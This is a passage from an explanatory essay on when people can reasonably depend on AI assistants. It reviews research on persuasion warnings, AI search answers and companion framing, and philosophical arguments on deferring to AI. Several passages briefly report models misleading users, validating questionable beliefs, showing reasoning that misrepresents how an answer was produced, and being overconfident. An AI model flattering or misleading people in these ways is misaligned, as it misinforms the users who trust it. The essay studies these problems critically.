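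The warning reduced the model's influence by 48.1% (confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). In absolute terms, the pooled reduction was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because the model changed people's views only modestly even without the warning. In the second experiment, some people were also told which side the model would argue for, but this more specific warning worked no better than the general one.

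General trust in AI fell by less than one point, which was not statistically significant, so people resisted the model's arguments without becoming noticeably more distrustful of AI overall. A study that measured only trust would have missed the effect, which is a reason not to use trust as a proxy for influence.

But resisting persuasion is different from detecting errors. The model mostly argued against people's existing opinions, so the warning kept them closer to those opinions whether or not the model's argument was good. Orchinik and Rand say future studies should test whether warnings can reduce manipulation without also reducing the influence of accurate AI. They didn't measure whether anyone consulted another source. They also asked for opinions right after the conversation, so their study doesn't show whether the protection lasts.

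A warning had no effect in the co-writing experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. The difference may be that a user in a political conversation can see the model making an argument and prepare to resist it, while a suggestion that completes her own sentence looks less like persuasion. The page about Kant would also have been a difficult case for a warning, because it seemed only to explain him.

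Short lessons about AI have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues showed people either no video or a five-minute video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The machine video, which explained how a model generates text, made almost no difference to how often people agreed with Theta overall (about 75% with or without it). But people who had seen it agreed with only 57% of the contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all groups, so they seem to have reacted more strongly to a visible problem. Half of the contradictory answers were right, so agreeing with fewer of them doesn't by itself mean that people made better decisions. The answers also had no links that people could have checked.

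The effect of explaining an AI system to users depends on the content of the explanation, and a company may write one that reassures them. Li and Aral tested Google's own explanation that its AI search uses high-quality web results to reduce errors. On average, the explanation had no effect on trust, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. It also reduced clicking.

### One answer above the links

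Other design choices, such as putting a single AI answer at the top of a search page, can make people more dependent. Click rates are lower on pages with such an answer. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) analysed 2.8 million search results from 2024 and 2025 and found that AI answers varied less than traditional results in every category of information. They also linked to fewer highly credible sources, more low-credibility sources, and fewer of the web's less-visited sites. Readers who follow the links may therefore start from a narrower selection than traditional results would offer.

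AI answers also appear most often in the kinds of searches that shape background beliefs. Li and Aral ran 11,372 searches in seven countries and got an AI answer for 56% of general-knowledge queries and 51% of health queries, but only 5% of shopping queries. Google gave an AI answer to 49% of queries worded as questions and 16% of those worded as statements, so someone who typed "Did Kant think lying is always wrong?" was probably more likely to get a single AI answer than someone who typed "Kant lying". These figures date from 2025 or earlier, and Google may have changed its practice since.

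Instead of putting a summary before its sources, a search engine could show three sources first and offer to summarise them, or keep the summary closed until the user opens a source. This would work like cognitive forcing and would probably be unpopular for the same reason.

### Presenting the assistant as a companion

A company can present its product as a friend, a tool or a machine. The evidence doesn't simply show that people defer more to a product presented as a friend. Chen and colleagues found that a video presenting language models as companions made people attribute more thoughts, intentions and feelings to them. They found this with 470 people in November 2024 and again with 604 people in August 2025.

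The companion video did not make people rely more on Theta's answers. Its viewers agreed with Theta 76.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% for people who saw no video, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the first experiment, people who saw the companion video trusted language models' output less than those who saw the tool video (4.31 versus 4.77 on a seven-point scale). People may think of a tool as something that works and a companion as someone with opinions. If so, a company that wants to discourage overreliance should be careful about calling its assistant "just a tool".

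The study shows that people's beliefs about what an assistant is can change without any change in how much they rely on it for facts. But participants watched only one video and answered trivia questions from an assistant they had never used, with nothing personal at stake. A companion might have more influence over a question such as whether a friend has behaved badly, particularly after months of conversation.

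### Products judged by ratings and return visits

Companies choose designs partly by whether users like the answers and come back, which can lead them to choose the wrong design. In the experiment with Theta, people were least likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with links and no explanation. But they rated how well those wrong answers were justified at only 3.90 out of 7, compared with 5.51 for wrong answers with an explanation and no links. A company that chose between the two designs by these ratings would pick the one that misled more people.

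Other findings also suggest, but don't prove, that a company seeking return visits may end up discouraging outside checks. The forcing designs that worked best were the least popular, people said they were more likely to return to a chatbot that approved of their behaviour, and Claude's users gave higher ratings to potentially disempowering conversations. However, users who catch an assistant in a serious mistake may leave, which gives the company a reason to help them avoid being misled. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, learning that the answer was wrong reduced people's trust far more than any label did. But that incentive doesn't apply to mistakes that users never discover, such as the nurse's.

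Outsiders can't easily find out how companies weigh these effects. Li and Aral point out that only the search companies can run such experiments on their real products, and that the companies are unlikely to publish the results.

### What developers put in writing

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are public documents that describe how each company wants its models to behave, and both companies revise them. In the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to express uncertainty where it matters and to avoid flattery. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to support people's independent thinking, but accepted reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection.

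Reflection is a demanding standard because people have to know what they are relying on. Nearly half of the people who donated their conversations to Cheng and colleagues said they used AI too much, so they did not fully endorse their habits. The nurse doesn't know that she relies on the assistant for the claim about lying, so she can't decide whether to endorse that reliance.

Some experiments offer evidence on whether models follow these documents, although none was designed to test this. GPT-5.1's ordinary answers misled players of the number game, whereas GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude sometimes validated users' questionable beliefs, but the conversations they studied predate the constitution published in January 2026, so they can't show whether Claude has followed it.

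A direct test could use questions on which experts are known to disagree. Auditors would ask each question neutrally, and then again after stating an opinion. They would count how often the assistant mentioned the disagreement, named a source for each side, and changed its answer to match the stated opinion. They would also need to watch real users, because people might not open the sources even if the assistant did everything its maker promised.

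## When is it reasonable to depend on an AI system?

Many people won't check an assistant's answer against a second source, however well a company designs the assistant. This is a problem only if they would do better by checking or by working out the answer themselves, and often they wouldn't.

### The case for deferring

Suppose the nurse answers 100 yes-or-no questions about moral philosophy. Alone she would get 60 right, while the assistant gets 90 right, and their errors are unrelated. On average they disagree on 42 questions, and the assistant is right on 36 of those. She gets 90 right if she always follows the assistant, but an average of 75 if she compromises by keeping her own answer in a random half of the disagreements.

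This idea underlies what philosophers call the track-record argument. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a stronger view called preemptionism, which holds that an authority's judgement should replace a person's own reasons, not just add to them. Lange (2025) concludes in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that the same should not hold for very reliable AI systems.

One of his reasons is that an authority can overlook something a non-expert knows. Suppose that in five of the 42 disagreements the nurse knows a relevant fact that the assistant lacks, and she is right in four of them. If she overrides the assistant in only those five cases, she gets 93 right. Feeling sure is not enough reason to override, because overriding helps only if she is right more than half the times she does it.

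Lange would have users treat an AI system's answer as a weighty reason among others. By default they should defer to a system that has earned authority, but hold back in four situations:

- the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable
- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
- the user has reasons of her own that the system probably didn't consider

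These four tests mostly protect people who already know something about the subject. A doctor reading a scan can apply all of them. The nurse had no opinion about Kant, knew of no bias and hadn't asked anyone else, so three of the tests gave her no reason to hold back. The fourth was hard to apply because a general assistant doesn't come with a list of the subjects it handles well.

Lange also sets a high standard for calling an AI system an authority, and thinks few current systems meet it. Narrow medical imaging tools come closest when they have gone through rigorous clinical trials. By that standard, the nurse could treat her assistant's answer as some evidence about Kant, but not as authoritative.

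### Does a source need beliefs?

Philosophers usually define an epistemic authority as someone who can inform others because she knows more than they do. Rico Hauswald wants to widen the definition to include "artificial epistemic authorities". *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) reports his point that people already defer to some things that have no beliefs. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) disagree in *Experts or Authorities?* because they think expertise requires understanding as well as accurate predictions.

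Bell doubts that redefining the terms will help anyone decide when to rely on AI. He proposes reasoning about an AI system as if it were a human witness, while keeping track of where the comparison fails. This approach seems more useful, because the nurse has to decide whether to believe the page regardless of what philosophers call its source.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) raise a more serious objection in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They compare human judgement with text generation at seven stages, and conclude that a language model forms no beliefs, can't monitor its own uncertainty and has nothing at stake if it is wrong. They use the term "epistemia" for the condition that results, in which plausible wording replaces evaluation and the user feels that she knows something she hasn't judged for herself. They argue that this happens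 even when the answers are accurate.

That last claim is hard to accept as a general objection to dependence. A patient who believes her doctor also skips the work of judging, and Hardwig counts her belief as rational. The doctor has done that work and, on this account, the model hasn't. But a thermometer does no judging either, and people reasonably trust it because someone has calibrated it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about calculators and clocks, which people trust for their design and past performance. It can be reasonable to rely on a system that has no beliefs when there is other evidence that it is accurate.

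Quattrociocchi and colleagues also claim that models "lack metacognition entirely", meaning they cannot monitor their own thinking. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes early signs of this ability, but adds that models often misjudge the limits of their knowledge and tend to be overconfident. Researchers can measure how well a model's expressed doubt matches its mistakes without deciding whether it has any inner sense of doubt.

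A model's lack of accountability is a harder objection to dismiss. A professor who misleads her students can lose her reputation, and they can ask her to defend what she told them. A model asked to defend an answer produces more text, which may be as plausible and as wrong as the first answer. People can hold the company behind the model responsible, but only if somebody notices the mistake.

### The practice around the model

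Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning about plausible text but think it rests on unfairly comparing a person who has a body, a history, colleagues and institutions with a bare model, without the documents, software and people that surround it in use. People also misjudge their own confidence and mistake correlations for causes. Their knowledge is reliable largely because written records, replication and hostile reviewers catch many of their errors.

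Cabitza and Colombo argue that whether people can reasonably rely on a model depends on the whole practice in which they use it. A telescope doesn't perceive anything and a database has no personal memories, yet both contribute to knowledge when people control how they use them and take responsibility for the results. Cabitza and Colombo imagine two clinicians using the same model. One just asks it a question. The other uses a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, keeps them visibly separate from the model's summary, shows where sources conflict, and requires her to verify and countersign each claim before it enters the patient's record. The second clinician has much better grounds for relying on what she reads.

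The example is a thought experiment, and its safeguards work only if people use them properly. A tired clinician could countersign everything without checking it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues expect document retrieval and similar additions to be partial remedies that may even make answers more persuasive. Li and Aral's experiment partly supports this view, since invented links raised trust as much as valid ones. But a link that nobody opens is a much weaker safeguard than a required check by a named person.

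The argument also gives little reassurance to someone using an assistant alone at home. The nurse had no guideline, no reviewer and no procedure for recording where the claim came from. Cabitza and Colombo note that even a correct statement can mislead by presenting a contested interpretation as settled. The page about Kant did something similar.

### Reliability that users can't see

A track record is a good reason to defer only if it covers the question at hand. Lack and colleagues warn that people may see an assistant do well at one task and assume it is competent at others. They contrast this with a washing machine that displays when a cycle will end. Its owner can check the prediction against the clock and soon learns how much to trust it.

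Suppose an assistant answers 98% of cooking questions and 80% of local history questions correctly. Someone who asks it 90 cooking questions and 10 local history questions will get right answers about 96% of the time. If she applies that figure to local history, she will expect one error in 25 answers when the real rate is one in five.

Goldman suggested that laypeople judge experts by signs such as their credentials, past record, interests and skill in answering critics. Most of these signs are missing or hard to interpret in an AI assistant. A user can infer little about an assistant's knowledge of Kant from its high score on a medical exam. Its answers to critics may show only that it can produce fluent text, and another assistant may agree with it because of shared training.

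Some assistants display steps of reasoning before they answer, which resembles what an expert would do. Lack and colleagues point out that these steps don't always match the process that produced the answer, and that users often see only a summary. They think companies should stop presenting such reasoning to users as an explanation. Their argument is conceptual, but it fits Kim and colleagues' finding that explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers.

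Deference can also stop people from learning that a source is bad. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a tension between using evidence to identify an authority and believing things on its authority. If the nurse drops her own reasons whenever the assistant contradicts them, she will never treat a contradiction as evidence against it. She needs some beliefs that she doesn't revise on its word, so that she can check its answers against them.

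### Losing the ability to notice failure

Even reasonable dependence on an AI system could weaken the skills people need to detect its failures. Lange worries that doctors, lawyers and engineers who always defer to a system will end up merely passing on its decisions. He argues that his view reduces this danger because it requires them to stay alert for reasons to override the system. But that requirement doesn't ensure that they will, and a doctor who finds a reason to override the system only once in a thousand scans will struggle to stay alert.

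Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, argue that people have handed skills over to writing, numbers and machines throughout history, and have often developed new ones in their place. They think the danger comes from delegating without deciding what people should still do themselves. They worry especially about delegating the evaluation of evidence, because a person who can no longer evaluate evidence can't supervise the system that does it for her.

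There is little evidence on whether depending on AI causes a lasting loss of skill. The four-week study by Rani and colleagues didn't establish one, and Marchal and colleagues say such effects may take years to appear. The loss also matters less if other people keep the skill. Patients don't need to be able to read scans as long as enough radiologists can. Whether it is reasonable for one person to depend on AI may therefore depend on whether others keep doing the task without it.

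### Conditions for a trustworthy system

Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, propose three properties that AI systems would need to deserve this kind of trust. The researchers focus mainly on "epistemic AI agents", which work without continuous human direction toward goals such as finding information, and which change what other people can know.

Besides getting facts right, a competent AI system should distinguish established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, and be able to explain why experts disagree. It should also recognise a firm consensus even when a vocal minority disputes it. When it takes in a new fact, it should update related claims. After the election of a new pope, for example, it may have to revise what it says about the Catholic Church's positions.

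Falsifiability means that others can find out if the system is wrong. The system should give the evidence for a conclusion, explain how it weighed conflicting sources, and state what would change the conclusion. The last property, which they call epistemically virtuous behaviour, covers truthfulness, honesty about the limits of one's knowledge, and willingness to revise a claim. They define this by how a system behaves, so the definition doesn't depend on the question about beliefs.

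They also ask for support outside the model, such as records of where content came from, public procedures for correcting errors, and "knowledge sanctuaries", which are protected collections that people have vetted. A user's aims can conflict, because a quick answer may satisfy her curiosity but keep her from gaining the deeper understanding she wants in the long run.

These are proposals for future systems, and Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that current ones fall short. Models often fail to distinguish fact from opinion, and nobody can yet reliably verify a model's account of its reasoning. Detailed explanations may also overwhelm users or make them overconfident. For someone like the nurse, a list of the evidence would be more useful than an account of the model's reasoning, because she or a colleague could look up a passage of Kant without knowing how the model reached its answer.

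Ordinary users can't test a system for any of these properties, so someone else would have to run the tests and publish the results for each subject. Marchal and colleagues want the public to help set the standards. Otherwise, the companies that sell the systems would also decide what counts as trustworthy.

### Who judges the sources?

Gutoreva and colleagues argue that assistants centralise the judging of sources. Someone who asks an assistant instead of using a search engine lets it judge which sources are credible as well as search for them. She may feel she understands the subject even though she can no longer check the answer.

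Newspaper readers have long let editors decide whom to believe, so letting an AI system decide isn't new. An assistant may also choose sources better than its user would, for example by ignoring a website that recommends a cure it sells.

But a reader can compare editors, and a bad editor misleads only one paper's readers. If one company's system systematically undervalues a certain kind of source, such as work in a minority language, the same omission can affect answers on thousands of subjects. Users who get only an answer, as the nurse did, also lose a chance to learn which sources are good. Someone who spends an hour reading about Kant may learn which authors explain him carefully, and can use that for her next question.

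### A unit conversion and a disputed war

Suppose someone asks an assistant to convert 154 pounds to kilograms. The answer is about 69.9, and anyone with a calculator can confirm it in ten seconds, because a pound has a fixed definition that doesn't depend on any AI system. A gross error, such as multiplying by 2.2 instead of dividing and getting 339, would also be easy to spot.

If the assistant gets one unit conversion in 1,000 wrong and a ten-second check catches every error, checking saves time on average only when a mistake would waste more than 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. A ruined cake wastes less time than that. A mistake in converting a patient's weight could lead to the wrong dose and do far more harm, so a nurse should check the same conversion that a baker can safely accept.

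Suppose someone asks an AI assistant who was to blame for the First World War. Historians have argued about this for a century. Fritz Fischer put most of the responsibility on Germany's leaders, while Christopher Clark spread it across several governments. The assistant's answer will contain facts that are easy to check, such as the date of Archduke Franz Ferdinand's assassination. Its judgement about blame is much harder to check, and there is no agreed error rate to use in deciding whether to rely on it. A second source might disagree, and historians who agree may have relied on the same archives or the same earlier book.

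| Use of the answer | Cost of a mistake | What a check involves | Is the answer enough by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting a weight for a recipe | A spoiled cake | Ten seconds with a calculator | Yes |
| Converting a patient's weight for a drug dose | Possible serious harm | Ten seconds with a calculator | No |
| Discussing blame for the war with a friend | A weak argument | Hours with several historians | Yes, as one view among others |
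| Teaching a class who was to blame | Thirty pupils learn one side | Hours with several historians | No |

The teacher can still use the assistant to find historians who disagree, then read them. Lack and colleagues defend a similarly limited use, in which a researcher chooses the articles, has AI summarise them, and checks the summary against the originals.

The nurse's question about Kant was at first like the chat with a friend, but it became more like the lesson. By the committee meeting, it would have been worth spending an hour reading a good book on Kant, but she had forgotten where her premise came from and nothing prompted her to check it.
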